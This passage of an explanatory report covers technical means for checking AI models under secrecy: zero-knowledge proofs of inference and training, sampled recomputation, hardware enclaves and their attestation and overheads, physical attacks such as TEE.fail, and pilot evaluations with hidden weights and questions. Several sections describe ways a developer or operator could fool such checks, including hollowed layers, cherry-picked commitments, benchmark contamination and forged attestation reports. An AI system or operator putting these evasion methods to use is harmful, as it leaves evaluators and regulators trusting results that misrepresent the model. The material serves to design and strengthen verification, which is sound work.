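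These steps would still leak some information, since g(y) and the disclosed values 9 and 16 depend on the hidden matrices. The prover therefore keeps such values inside commitments and proves that the checks succeed on them. It can also derive the random challenges by hashing its earlier messages, so the verifier doesn't have to be online and anyone can check the resulting file later.

The arithmetic uses whole numbers, so the proof applies to a rounded copy of the model. For LLaMA-2-13B, rounding raised perplexity only from 6.520 to 6.528. An evaluator should still score the rounded copy, since rounding might change a few borderline refusals.

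### Proving times for inference

Proving times have fallen quickly, but the published figures cover different things. *DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026) reports proofs of complete generated answers from GPT-2 and Gemma 3. *Cryptographic proofs over inference*, an analysis by the consultancy noze, collects the claims of Attestable, a start-up that announced $20 million in funding in August 2026.

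| System | Model and input | Proving time | Verification time | Proof size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | LLaMA-2-7B, 2,048 tokens | 620 s | 2.4 s | 183 kB |
| zkLLM | LLaMA-2-13B, 2,048 tokens | 803 s | 4.0 s | 188 kB |
| DeepProve | GPT-2 | 0.34 s per token | 1–3.7 s | Not given |
| DeepProve | Gemma 3 | 0.70 s per token | 1–3.7 s | Not given |
| zkLLMPoT | Four models of 1.1–1.5 billion weights, 512 tokens | 41–59 s | 0.4 s | 17–20 MiB |
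| zkLLMPoT | 13 billion weights, 512 tokens | 131 s | Under 0.5 s | Not given |
| Attestable | Gemma 4 31B, about 16,000 tokens | About 5 minutes | 0.16–0.65 s | 4.4–7.9 MiB |

Sun and colleagues used one A100, an older data-centre GPU, which would probably take about a third of a second to process the same 2,048 tokens without a proof. On that estimate, the proof makes processing a few thousand times slower. Sun and colleagues describe zkLLM as proving the entire inference, but Gailly and colleagues, several of whom work for a company that sells proofs, say it covers only certain parts of the calculation, such as softmax.

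The zkLLMPoT times warrant more caution because Liang and colleagues timed each type of operation separately on artificial numbers and added up the results. The same shortcut made some encrypted-inference totals unreliable.

Attestable reports the most striking figure, 53 tokens per second on one H100, which implies the five minutes in the table and a slowdown of very roughly 150 to 300 times. The company labels its results as alpha. They are also the hardest to check, because it has not named the proof system and had released nothing by 12 August that would let outsiders repeat the test.

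Short inputs take a long time to prove relative to their length. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) ran DeepProve's software on 32 processor threads and measured proving times of 104 seconds for the smallest GPT-2 and 526 seconds for the large version, both with only 16 tokens. Increasing the input from four tokens to 32 raised the time by a factor of only about 1.8, so most of the proving time at these lengths doesn't depend on the number of tokens.

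Multiplying the time for one pass by the number of tokens can badly overstate the total, because a single pass can cover a finished answer, whose tokens are all already known. The 803 seconds that Sun and colleagues measured were for 2,048 tokens. *DiFR* (2025) repeats an estimate that zkLLM would need 18 days to prove a 2,000-token answer, plus 23 days for commitments, but the developer commits to the weights only once.

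At 803 seconds each, proofs for 1,000 benchmark answers would take about nine days on one GPU. The developer can spread the work over many GPUs and generate the proofs after the test. The evaluator might also ask for only some of the proofs. *IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026) takes this approach to catch providers that substitute cheaper models. If the developer had used another model for 50 of the 1,000 answers, checking 90 at random would reveal the substitution about 99% of the time. If it had changed only one especially damaging answer, a sample of that size would catch the change 9% of the time. The developer must hand over all the answers before it learns which ones the evaluator will check.

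### Proofs of training

Proving that a model was trained as claimed takes much more work, because the proof has to cover the backward pass and the update in every iteration. Kaizen, a system from 2024, uses recursion to keep the final proof the same size however long training lasts. *Zero-Knowledge Proof-based Verifiable Decentralized Machine Learning in Communication Network* (2023) explains that each iteration's proof shows that the iteration was correct and that a valid proof exists for the previous iteration.

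Even with recursion, making each proof takes time. Liang and colleagues list Kaizen's proving time as 882 seconds per iteration for VGG-11, an image classifier with 10.1 million weights. The proof is 1.63 megabytes, and a verifier can check it in 0.13 seconds. At 882 seconds each, proving 10,000 iterations would take 102 days, for a model about a thousand times smaller than LLaMA-2-13B.

Later systems reduce the work by proving less. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) covers only LoRA updates, which leave most of the weights frozen. Proving a step on 2,048 tokens took 16.8 seconds with eight-column LoRA matrices and 31.2 seconds with 16-column ones. At the faster rate, 10,000 steps would take about two days to prove. The final proof was 4.1 megabytes, and a laptop checked it in 0.18 seconds.

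zkLLMPoT leaves out the training history altogether and proves how well the finished model performs. The auditor states in advance which loss it will accept, the developer commits to the weights, and only then does the auditor reveal its test passages. Liang and colleagues cite a case in which adapting a model to biomedical text reduced its loss on new text from 1.32 to 0.99. A customer paying for such an adaptation could require a proven loss below 1.1, for example.

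This may be enough for a customer that only wants a working model. It would show that the operator hadn't stopped training far too early, and the computation required doesn't depend on the length of training. But it wouldn't show which data the operator used, so a model with hidden malicious behaviour could pass. A proof of every training step on an agreed dataset would rule out extra examples, though not harmful ones already in the dataset.

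Neither kind of proof hides a hospital's records from the cloud company that trains on them. The hospital would need verifiable FHE for that.

### Proofs for audits and benchmark scores

An auditor may want to know about the training data as well as the model's performance. *Engineering Trustworthy Machine-Learning Operations with Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2025) describes ZKAUDIT, a 2024 system that proves properties of the training process and the data without revealing the data or the weights. An auditor could use such a system to check whether a particular document was in the training set. For an image classifier with 3.5 million weights, Liang and colleagues report that ZKAUDIT takes 328 seconds per training iteration and produces a 9-kilobyte proof that takes 6 milliseconds to check.

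South and colleagues proposed in 2024 that developers publish proofs that a model with fixed, secret weights achieved a stated score on a public benchmark. Any customer could then check the score without rerunning the benchmark. However, because the questions are public, a developer could train on them before committing to the weights.

Choosing the questions after the commitment, as in zkLLMPoT, solves this problem for one test. Liang and colleagues let the auditor choose what to measure, such as the model's loss on a set of refusals or the difference in its loss between two groups. But the developer needs the questions to make the proof, so after using a set once, the auditor has to assume that the questions may end up in training data. Using each set only once is practical for multiple-choice questions, but much less so for a test that took biologists months to write.

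### Recomputing a sample of the outputs

Instead of using proofs, the verifier could rerun some of the questions on a computer it trusts. Rerunning 5% of them would add roughly 5% to the test's computation, whereas a proof would make the test hundreds or thousands of times slower. But the trusted computer needs the weights, so the developer would have to accept a neutral machine or an enclave whose attestation shows what software it is running.

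The two runs may also disagree when everyone is honest. Computers round each result to a limited number of digits, so the order in which numbers are added can change the total. If a chip keeps three digits, adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100.4, which rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. But adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 100 plus 0.8 rounds to 101. A GPU splits long sums among thousands of small processors, and the split can depend on the chip, the software and how many other prompts the GPU is handling.

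These differences are tiny, but a language model can magnify them. If two possible next tokens have almost the same score, rounding can determine which one is chosen, and the rest of the answer will then differ. In a mixture-of-experts model, rounding can also change which experts the router picks.

A verifier can handle varying results by feeding the recorded answer back into the model one token at a time, so an early difference doesn't affect everything after it. If the verifier also uses the same random seed for choosing tokens, it can predict nearly every choice and accept mismatches only where the scores were almost tied. A cheaper model would produce too many other mismatches. A cheat could still exploit this allowance a little by choosing freely between near-tied tokens. *AViD Workshop 2026* reports that Roy Rinberg of Harvard presented a prototype that overcomes varying results, and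 that another session covered how to log inputs and outputs securely for later checks.

Training is harder to repeat because small differences between GPUs accumulate over thousands of updates. Liang and colleagues cite a 2024 method by Srivastava, Arora and Boneh that controls these differences well enough for an auditor to repeat the training. The trainer computes with extra digits, rounds the intermediate results, and records which way it rounded the close cases so that the auditor can round them the same way. The auditor still needs the data and enough hardware to rerun the training.

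Other checks fall between recomputation and full proofs. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), the prover commits to all the intermediate numbers of a run, then reveals a few along random paths through the network. Committing took 5.8 milliseconds for Llama-2-7B, compared with 388 seconds to make a zkLLM proof in the same study. The method assumes that models that behave differently also have clearly different intermediate numbers. This assumption is based on statistical observation and could fail against a clever cheat. Each check also reveals some of the weights.

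*Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) uses the secrecy of the prompt to check that the provider ran the model correctly. The user hides test tokens at random positions in a prompt that the provider cannot read. For one pass of Llama-2-7B, a version using multi-party computation was about 15 times faster than a zero-knowledge proof.

### From a valid proof to a safe model

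A valid proof ties an output to the committed weights, but those weights may not be what the developer's description suggests. *Hollow-LLM Attack* (Gong, Liu and Li, 2026) shows how a provider can pass off a small model as a large one. Each layer of a language model adds its result to its input. If the provider fills a layer's last matrix with zeros, the layer adds nothing, and the provider can skip it when answering. The published design still lists the layer, the number of weights is as advertised, and the proof is valid because the equations hold.

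This would cheat a customer who paid for a large model. It matters less for a safety score, which still measures how the committed weights behave, but it would matter to a regulator that used model size to decide which rules apply. A proof of inference also doesn't show how much computation went into training. According to *AViD Workshop 2026*, two research groups are working on proofs of the amount of training computation.

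How informative the score is depends on the test questions. A proof that a model refused 98 of 100 dangerous requests doesn't show how the model would respond to the same requests in another language. Liang and colleagues warn that their proofs don't guarantee a model's safety more broadly. A developer could also commit to many versions of a model and release only the proof with the best score, much as one laboratory did with its Chatbot Arena results. A public, dated list of every commitment would make this easier to notice.

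A proof made during a test also doesn't show that customers get the same weights afterwards. Developers could address this by attaching proofs to ordinary answers, or to a random sample of them, using the same commitment as in the test. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduces FlashProve, a system for proving that a particular model produced each response. The paper suggests that such proofs could expose a routing service that secretly substitutes another model, or an attacker who tampers with the output, and could help verify compliance with limits on the pace of AI development.

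A proof covers only the calculation the parties agreed to prove. Most products add hidden instructions to the user's prompt and pass the model's answer through a filter, and either can make a model more or less dangerous. An evaluator would have to include them in the commitment, or test the model without them and say so when publishing the score.

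## Hardware enclaves in commercial use

Unlike FHE, an enclave works on readable data. The data stay encrypted in transit to the computer and in its main memory. The processor decrypts them inside the chip, runs an ordinary program on them and encrypts whatever leaves. The program runs at close to normal speed, thousands of times faster than under FHE. But the data stay secret only if nobody can open the chip or make it leak them, whereas FHE relies on the difficulty of a mathematical problem that anyone can study.

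Early enclaves, such as Intel's SGX, protected a single application and had little memory. Gloria Z (2026), in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, explains that newer systems from Intel (TDX) and AMD (SEV-SNP) protect a whole virtual machine (software that behaves like a separate computer). Existing AI programs can run inside one with few changes.

### Checking an enclave before sending secrets

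The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each processor. The chip derives a private signing key from them, and the manufacturer publishes a certificate for the matching public key, so anyone can check that a signature came from a genuine chip. Each time an enclave starts, the chip creates a temporary key to encrypt the enclave's memory, and destroys it when the enclave stops. The operator's software still manages the memory but can read only ciphertext. But it can still see which parts of the memory the enclave uses and when, which sometimes reveals information about the data.

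Hiding the memory would achieve little if the operator could secretly choose the program. The chip therefore keeps a record, called a measurement, of the software it loads. Each layer of software measures the next one before handing over control, starting with the firmware, the lowest-level software. If H is a hash function and Lᵢ is the i-th layer, the record after that layer is:

Mᵢ = H(Mᵢ₋₁, H(Lᵢ))

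Changing one byte of the operating system therefore changes every later value.

Suppose the institute wants to send its test questions to an enclave. Trask and colleagues describe a check that works as follows:

1. The institute picks a random number, called a nonce, and sends it to the enclave.
2. The enclave generated its own pair of keys when it started. The chip signs a report containing the measurements, the nonce and the enclave's public key.
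3. The institute checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificates, the nonce against the one it sent, and the measurements against the values it expects.
4. If everything matches, the institute encrypts its questions so that only the holder of the enclave's private key can read them. The developer runs the same check before sending its weights.

Without the nonce, the operator could reuse a report made before it changed the software. Without the public key, the operator could pass on a genuine report from a real enclave while sending the questions to an ordinary computer.

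A measurement is a long number, so the institute also needs to know which program it stands for. With reproducible builds, the same public source code always produces exactly the same file, so anyone can build the program and calculate the measurement it should have. The institute can do this itself or leave it to someone it trusts. One honest person who rebuilds the program and gets a different number is enough to expose a substitution. This doesn't work for the lowest layers of firmware, whose source code is secret. Users have to trust the manufacturer for those, but the attestation report includes the firmware's version, so they can refuse an outdated one.

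The report also shows which program is running, but not whether that program is safe. If the approved software accepts remote logins, an administrator could log in and change the code after the chip has signed the report. Designers therefore remove remote login and restrict the messages that programs can send out. With suitable software, an enclave can keep the inputs secret, ensure that the result is correct, and control who reads it by encrypting the final score for the institute alone.

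### Adding a GPU

Large models run on GPUs, which are separate chips with their own memory. According to NVIDIA, its H100 was the first GPU that could join an enclave. Each H100 has an identity key fused into it. When it starts in confidential mode, it wipes its memory and sets up a hardware firewall. Software inside the processor's enclave then checks the GPU's certificate and signed report, and confirms that NVIDIA has not revoked the certificate. The two chips agree on keys for the link between them.

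The processor blocks the GPU from reading the enclave's memory directly. Instead, NVIDIA's driver, which runs inside the enclave, encrypts the data and puts them in unprotected memory that both chips can reach. The GPU then fetches and decrypts them. Commands to the GPU are also encrypted. The data stay in plaintext inside the GPU. NVIDIA doesn't encrypt the GPU's memory, which sits in the same package as the GPU's cores, and considers it secure against "everyday physical attack tools".

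This arrangement leaves plaintext in two chips, often from two manufacturers, and a leak from either exposes it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) describes a stricter alternative in which only the GPU can decrypt the data, and the main processor passes along ciphertext.

### What users have to trust

Users of an enclave on rented hardware depend on several parties at once:

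- The chip manufacturers must keep their certification keys safe and not vouch for a fake chip.
- The closed firmware must measure the software correctly and contain no way in for an attacker.
- The open software must have no serious flaws, since a bug in any layer can expose everything inside the enclave.
- Someone must keep attackers with tools away from the hardware.

The first two are hard for outsiders to check. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, a security study of NVIDIA's GPU system, describes the system as proprietary, highly complex and difficult to inspect. Gloria Z thinks the biggest problem with using enclaves in AI governance is that hardware is hard to audit.

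In the simplest arrangement, the cloud company checks the enclave's report for the customer, even when the customer wants protection from that company. Lugani and Narjala (2026) announced in *Verifiable, private AI* that customers of one Google Cloud service can now have Intel check the reports instead.

### The cost of running a model

The usual figure for the overhead of a GPU enclave is under 5%. Trask and colleagues cite a 2023 NVIDIA post for it, but the post gives no overall percentage. NVIDIA reports there that speed is close to normal when a program does a lot of computing for each byte of input. Phala's *Confidential Computing on Nvidia H100 GPU* (2024), a summary from a confidential-computing company, puts the overhead below 5% for most typical queries.

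Other tests have found losses from almost none to about 40%. *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* (2024) reports an average loss below 9%. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026) reports tests done for Anonym, a part of Mozilla, on a rented Google Cloud machine. *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs* (Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues, 2025) covers a GPU that repeatedly switched models. Asad and Grunseid (2026), who work for Confidential.ai, which sells this kind of protection, tested the newer B200 in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* gives the company's own results from July 2026 for the B300.

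The table shows the throughput lost in confidential mode, as a share of the unprotected throughput.

| Test | Hardware | Model and conditions | Throughput lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* | 1 H100 | Llama-3.1-8B | 7% |
| *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* | H100 | Llama-3.1-70B | Close to 0 |
| Wang and colleagues | 1 H100 | Mistral-7B | 15% |
| Wang and colleagues | 1 H100 | Qwen3-30B | 17% |
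| Martínez Ibarra and colleagues | 1 H100 | Several models, swapped in and out | 31–41% |
| Asad and Grunseid | 1 B200 | Qwen3-8B, standard software | 34–39% |
| Asad and Grunseid | 1 B200 | Qwen2.5-72B, modified software | 1.2% (median), 6.5% (worst) |
| Asad and Grunseid | 8 B200s | MiniMax-M2.7, 2,048-token answers | About 3% |
| Asad and Grunseid | 8 B200s | MiniMax-M2.7, 256-token answers | 14% |
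| NVIDIA | B300 server | Qwen3.5-397B | 1.0–7.5% |

Some of these figures differ from the published ones. Wang and colleagues report losses of 17.7% and 21.1% because they divide the difference by the slower, protected rate. NVIDIA advertises 98% of normal performance, but only two of its 14 settings reached that level, and four lost more than 5%. Losses under 5% are therefore achievable for well-tuned systems running suitable work.

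Much of the variation on a single GPU comes from software. The main processor starts each small piece of the GPU's work with a separate command, and Asad and Grunseid found that confidential mode adds about 12 microseconds to each one. In one test, generating the next token for eight prompts at once took about 185 commands, which added 2.3 milliseconds to a step that normally took 4.5. Recording the whole sequence in advance and sending it as a single command removes most of this delay. In a synthetic test, it reduced the slowdown factor from 2.41 to 1.04.

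The other large delay occurs when the processor copies each new token back from the GPU. Normally the GPU keeps working during the copy, but in confidential mode it has to wait. Asad and Grunseid removed the wait by moving the copying to a separate worker program. When they wrote, popular software for running models did not yet include this change by default, so an ordinary user could easily lose a third of the GPU's capacity. Wang and colleagues did not trace what caused their losses, so it is unclear how much the same changes would help on their H100.

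Swapping models is slow because all the weights have to cross the encrypted link each time. This hardly matters for a safety test, which loads one model and then asks it hundreds of questions. The 16 gigabytes of Llama-3-8B would load in about five seconds at 3.5 gigabytes per second, the slowest rate Asad and Grunseid report.

With several GPUs, the links between them also need encryption. The GPUs exchange a lot of data at once when processing a prompt but spread the exchanges over many steps when generating an answer, so encryption reduces speed more when answers are short, as they are in many safety benchmarks. Even so, the slowdown is small. At Asad and Grunseid's speeds, 1,000 answers of 256 tokens would take about 2.9 minutes in confidential mode instead of 2.5. FHE would take an estimated 76 days to generate 1,000 slightly shorter answers from a far smaller model.

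### Training on several GPUs

Training requires more communication between GPUs. In a common method, each GPU works on different examples, then the GPUs add up their gradients so that they all make the same update to the weights. On eight B200s, Asad and Grunseid found that a training step for a model with 41 billion weights took 15.8 seconds instead of 13.95, or 13% longer. A mixture-of-experts model of similar size took 11% longer. With 8-bit numbers, the first model took 24% longer, a result not included in their headline range of 10–13%.

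Lee, Wang and colleagues (2025) found much larger slowdowns in *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training*. With four GPUs, training steps took 8.68 times as long on average, and 41.6 times as long for GPT-2-XL, a language model with about 1.5 billion weights.

The slowdown comes from the number of separate messages. The GPUs pass pieces of the gradient around a ring, and the sender must encrypt each message and the receiver must decrypt it. For n GPUs and k rounds of summing gradients, each GPU performs 4k(n − 1) of these operations. GPT-2-XL had 142 rounds per training step, so with four GPUs, each GPU performs 1,704 operations per step. Sending fewer, larger messages reduced the slowdown from 41.6 times to about three times.

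Lee and colleagues did not measure NVIDIA's own encryption between GPUs, because the company had not released the software for it. They wrote a substitute and checked it against a real H100 enclave, but only with one GPU. On the B200, which has built-in encryption for these links, Asad and Grunseid found that the links lost only 11–18% of their bandwidth, although short transfers between GPUs still took about four times as long as usual. This newer result is a better guide to current hardware, but it comes from a vendor and from a different way of dividing the work.

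### Models too large for one server

NVIDIA's confidential mode can cover up to eight Blackwell GPUs. Eight B200s, with 183 usable gigabytes each, provide nearly 1.5 terabytes, which is too little for a model whose weights alone take up several terabytes. This helps explain why *AViD Workshop 2026*, from May, describes enclaves as typically impractical for the largest models.

A developer could spread such a model over several servers, each with its own enclave. But Asad and Grunseid explain that confidential mode blocks the fast route GPUs normally use to send data straight to the network. The data must instead pass through the main processor at both ends, over links that ran at 3.5 to 10 gigabytes per second in their tests, compared with about 50 without protection. They did not measure how much this slows a model down. A new standard called TDISP should let GPUs and network cards join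 the protected area directly, but the hardware they tested did not yet support it.

This bottleneck is probably much worse for training than for inference. If each server runs some of the model's layers during inference, it only has to send the next server one list of numbers per token. A list of 16,384 numbers is about 32 kilobytes, so even the slowest link could carry 100,000 tokens per second. Training a model with a trillion weights could require servers to exchange a gradient for every weight, or about two terabytes per update at 16 bits each.

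Newer products put many more GPUs in one protected area. VentureBeat reports that NVIDIA's Vera Rubin NVL72, a rack with 72 GPUs, encrypts every link inside it, and names AMD's Helios as an alternative built on open standards. NVIDIA says in *Confidential AI Solutions* that its Rubin generation performs comparably to unprotected systems, but the tests described above used at most eight GPUs, so the only support for this claim is NVIDIA's own statement. A protected rack would largely remove the memory limit for inference, but training a frontier model still takes many racks.

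### Services already in use

Several companies now use enclaves to process private requests from their customers. Google's Private AI Compute handles requests that are too demanding for a phone. The phone encrypts the request and sends it to servers running in enclaves, which pass it to Google's AI chips, called TPUs. Google hired the security company NCC Group to review the system, and *Private AI Compute in the Cloud* (Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues, 2025) describes the results of the 100 person-day review.

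The reviewers found several flaws. The most notable was that an attacker might be able to identify a user from the timing of messages under particular conditions. They rated this flaw hard to exploit, and Google replied that traffic from many users makes it difficult to identify anyone this way. The review did not cover the phone apps or the underlying AMD-based enclave platform.

Anderson and colleagues conclude that no single dishonest Google employee should be able to read users' data, but that Google as a whole could. The phone trusts a public key built into its software, and a central Google system called Borg Prime checks the servers' attestation reports. Google could, for example, have Borg Prime approve a modified server. Google also designs the TPUs, and the reviewers consider its power to read the data unavoidable, since whoever builds the hardware could add a hidden way to copy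 it. Google plans to let outside experts inspect the attestation evidence.

That protection may be enough for someone who wants a phone to summarise private messages, but it would not be enough for an institute testing one of Google's own models, because Google as an organisation would have a reason to want the test questions.

Apple's Private Cloud Compute, which does a similar job for Apple devices, divides control of the system among more companies. Lugani and Narjala announced in June 2026 that Apple was extending the service to Google Cloud, using Intel processors, NVIDIA GPUs and Google's own security chip. Google operates the machines but does not make the processors or GPUs that handle the data. To read Apple users' requests, Google would probably need help from Intel or NVIDIA, or a flaw in their chips. Apple's willingness to put its customers' data on a competitor's computers is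 some evidence that large companies take these guarantees seriously, though contracts and reputation also protect Apple.

Anthropic and the security company Pattern Labs have published a design, but it does not describe a running service. They treat the secrecy of users' data and the secrecy of the model as separate goals, since a system can protect either one without the other. In their design, letting users check what the software does with their data is optional. Without that check, users have to trust the model owner as well as the cloud company. A safety institute would need the check, because it wants to hide its questions from the model owner.

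The design covers only inference and leaves out the security of links between GPUs. However, it suggests that the developer of a dangerous model might keep the weights inside enclaves from the start of training, so that even its own staff could never copy them. Any outside test would then have to run in an enclave too.

### Attacks with physical access

In October 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published an attack called TEE.fail. They placed a device between a server's processor and its memory, using equipment that cost less than $1,000, and extracted secret keys from enclaves on recent Intel and AMD processors. The attacker needs physical access to the server and control of its operating system. Two similar attacks on servers with older memory, WireTap and Battering RAM, had appeared a few weeks earlier. The device for Battering RAM cost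 about $50.

The keys that TEE.fail extracted from Intel chips included ones that sign attestation reports. An operator with such a key could forge a report that presents an ordinary computer as a genuine enclave. The institute would see a valid signature, a fresh nonce and the expected measurements, and would then send its questions to a machine where the operator could read them. TEE.fail also showed that forged reports could undermine NVIDIA's GPU protection, which depends on the enclave in the main processor.

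Intel and AMD replied that their enclaves are not designed to resist such physical attacks, and AMD said it did not plan to release a fix. This position is reasonable for most cloud customers, because they mainly need protection from hackers and dishonest employees, and large cloud companies guard their buildings.

Enclaves offer much less assurance when the suspected attacker is the operator. A developer that hosts its own safety test owns the building, controls the operating system and can work on the server for as long as it likes. The same problem can arise when the developer and the cloud host belong to one company. In the 2026 trial with Gemini, Trask and colleagues used an enclave on Google Cloud to hide the questions from Google DeepMind.

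Physical attacks also put model weights at risk. A report by the research organisation RAND, cited by Pattern Labs and Anthropic, recommends enclaves for models that capable states might try to steal, but requires those enclaves to protect against physical attacks. Judging by Intel's and AMD's replies, their chips do not meet that requirement on their own.

*AViD Workshop 2026* suggests putting servers in enclosures that prevent tampering, or at least detect and record it, but warns that attestation is unlikely to be enough in a data centre controlled by a hostile state. For a safety test, the institute and the developer could instead choose a host that neither of them controls. That host would have to record the identities of the chips it installed, and the institute would accept reports only from those chips. Otherwise, someone could sign a convincing report with a key extracted from a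 server anywhere, since an ordinary attestation report does not prove where the chip is.

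## Pilot evaluations with hidden weights and hidden questions

A few small trials have tested whether two organisations will agree to put their secrets into protected hardware, which speed tests cannot show. Most used PySyft, an open-source library from the nonprofit OpenMined that lets one party run code on another party's data. PySyft manages how the code is submitted, reviewed and approved, but the underlying hardware has to protect the secrets from the operator.

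### Searching a training set without reading it

In the simplest trial, only one side kept anything hidden. EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, held a training dataset and acted as the developer. An outside evaluator wanted to know whether the data contained dangerous biological knowledge. OpenMined's *Third-party evaluation to identify risks in LLMs' training data* says the real aim was to learn whether the evaluator could find this out without direct access to the documents.

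There were more than 200,000 documents, most of them ordinary web pages. The UK AI Safety Institute (UK AISI) had supplied a non-public collection with a lot of sensitive material on three biological agents: the soil bacterium *Bacillus subtilis*, the influenza virus and RSV, a common respiratory virus. These were fairly harmless stand-ins for more dangerous agents.

The evaluator began with mock data, which had the same format as the real documents but invented contents. It wrote a search program, tested it on the mock data and submitted it to EleutherAI, which could read the program and ask for changes. After approval, the program ran on the real data. EleutherAI then reviewed the results and released a summary but not the documents.

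The program used a standard search method called TF-IDF, which scores a document by how often it contains the search term and gives rare terms more weight. In a common version, the weight is ln(N/n), where N is the number of documents and n is the number that contain the term. With 200,000 documents, a term that occurs in 20 of them gets a weight of 9.2, and a term that occurs in half of them gets 0.7.

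The table shows EleutherAI's published results. Precision is the share of returned documents that were relevant, and recall is the share of relevant documents that the search returned.

| Search term | Recall | Precision | Part of the dataset returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| influenza | 0.57 | 0.21 | 0.03% |
| RSV | 0.60 | 0.11 | 0.03% |
| subtilis | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.01% |

For RSV, the search returned about 60 of the 200,000 documents (0.03%). Only six or seven of these were relevant, and the search missed about four others. That was still enough to answer the evaluator's yes-or-no question. But the partners could calculate precision and recall only because they already knew which documents were dangerous. In a real test, an empty result could mean that the data is clean or that the search worked poorly. EleutherAI and OpenMined therefore advise evaluators to measure how well a method works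 before using it on data they cannot see.

The documents stayed hidden from the evaluator, but EleutherAI could read the search terms. The evaluator also had to trust that the result was correct, because it had no proof that the program had run on the promised data. A dishonest developer could have removed the worst documents beforehand, or offered a dataset that it had never used for training. Both organisations list this kind of proof as future work.

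### The 2024 trial with GPT-2

The next trial used an enclave to hide both the model and the benchmark. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* (Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues) describes how OpenMined ran it in 2024 with staff from UK AISI and Anthropic. The trial used public stand-ins for both assets. GPT-2, an old OpenAI model, replaced a secret Anthropic model, and five rows of CAMEL-bio, a biology dataset, replaced a secret benchmark.

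Each organisation ran a PySyft server that held its asset and a mock version of it. A third copy of PySyft ran in an enclave on Microsoft's Azure cloud, with an AMD processor and an NVIDIA H100 GPU. A researcher from either side could write test code against the mocks and submit it with rules about which inputs the code could use and who would receive the output. Both organisations read the code and signed it. The enclave then fetched the model and the questions over encrypted links, ran the test, sent the result to the researcher, erased what remained and shut down.

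If the enclave worked as intended, neither organisation could see the other's data, and Microsoft could not see either organisation's data. But the reviewers could read all the code, including the model's architecture, which a company would normally want to hide. Services run by Microsoft and NVIDIA checked the attestation, so Microsoft helped verify an enclave in its own data centre. Trask and colleagues point out that anyone could run such a service, but the participants would still have to trust whoever did.

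Agreeing on the test and running it took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on one call. Moving the assets, running the model and returning the result took 1 minute and 11 seconds of this, so about 96% of the time went on discussion and approval. The organisers also wanted to assess how long each organisation took to get internal permission for the trial, but they gave no figure, and it could easily have been weeks. Participants found the technical detail excessive and asked for something as simple as the padlock a web browser shows for a secure connection.

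Because nobody's secrets were at risk, the trial could not show whether a company would put valuable weights through the same process. OpenMined later acknowledged this.

### Attestable Audits

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, designed a protocol that continues after the test is over. It guards against the risk, noted in Future of Life Institute's *verifiable training of ai models*, that a malicious provider could give users a different model from the one audited. The protocol has three steps:

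1. **Preparation, which is optional.** The developer sends its encrypted model to an enclave, which makes a smaller version by storing each weight in fewer bits. The enclave publishes a signed statement that links the fingerprints of the two versions.
2. **Audit.** The developer sends the encrypted model to a new enclave, and the auditor sends its encrypted code and questions. The enclave runs the test in a sandbox, an isolated area for code that might misbehave, and releases a single overall result. A signed statement ties this result to the fingerprints of the model, the code and the questions, and goes into a public log.
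3. **Use.** A customer sends a prompt to another enclave, which shuts down if the weights it has loaded do not match the audited fingerprint. The answer comes with a signed statement that links it to the prompt, the model and the audit result.

A customer who received a harmful answer could show a regulator that it came from a model that had passed the audit.

In the PySyft trials, the model or data owner could read the evaluator's code before it ran. In *Attestable Audits*, the auditor shows its code only to a regulator, so the developer has to rely on the sandbox and the small size of the result to protect the weights. A score between 0 and 500 contains at most nine bits of information, while eight billion weights at four bits each take up 32 billion bits. An auditor could therefore steal almost nothing through the score, but could steal much more if the code could return long texts.

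Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, which had no GPU. They tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, reduced to four bits per weight, on 500 prompts from each of three public benchmarks: multiple-choice questions from MMLU, news articles from XSum to summarize, and prompts from ToxicChat, some of which try to provoke harmful answers. For comparison, they also ran the same four-bit model outside an enclave and ran a 16-bit version on a GPU.

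| Set-up | Tokens per second | Cost per 100,000 tokens | MMLU accuracy | Toxic answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enclave, 4 processor cores | 1.84 | $5.80 | 51.4% | 2.4% |
| No enclave, 4 cores | 2.04 | $2.61 | 52.6% | 2.0% |
| No enclave, 8 cores | 3.54 | $3.01 | 48.6% | 1.7% |
| No enclave, GPU | 202 | $0.12 | 58.9% | 2.6% |

The enclave itself reduced the speed by only about 10%, but it roughly doubled the cost because it needed a larger machine. Running without a GPU raised the cost far more. Schnabl and colleagues report a cost 21.7 times that of a GPU, but that is for four CPU cores without an enclave. With the enclave, the ratio is about 48. Neither ratio is a good estimate for current hardware, because running a GPU in an enclave usually reduces its throughput by well under half.

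The accuracy figures show a weakness in the preparation step. The signed statement proves that the small model came from the large one, but not that the two behave alike. The small model scored 7.5 percentage points lower on MMLU, partly because some of its answers were in the wrong format. The two models gave toxic answers at similar rates, but 2.4% of 500 is only 12 answers, too few to show that the models are equally safe.

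One team played every part in this prototype, using a public model and public questions, so it demonstrated the engineering but not trust between organisations. Amazon also makes the Nitro hardware and runs the cloud, so it could cheat without another company's help. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the audit on enclaves from several manufacturers, so that anyone who trusted at least one manufacturer could believe the result. But every enclave would hold the weights and questions, so a single broken one would expose them.

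### Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite

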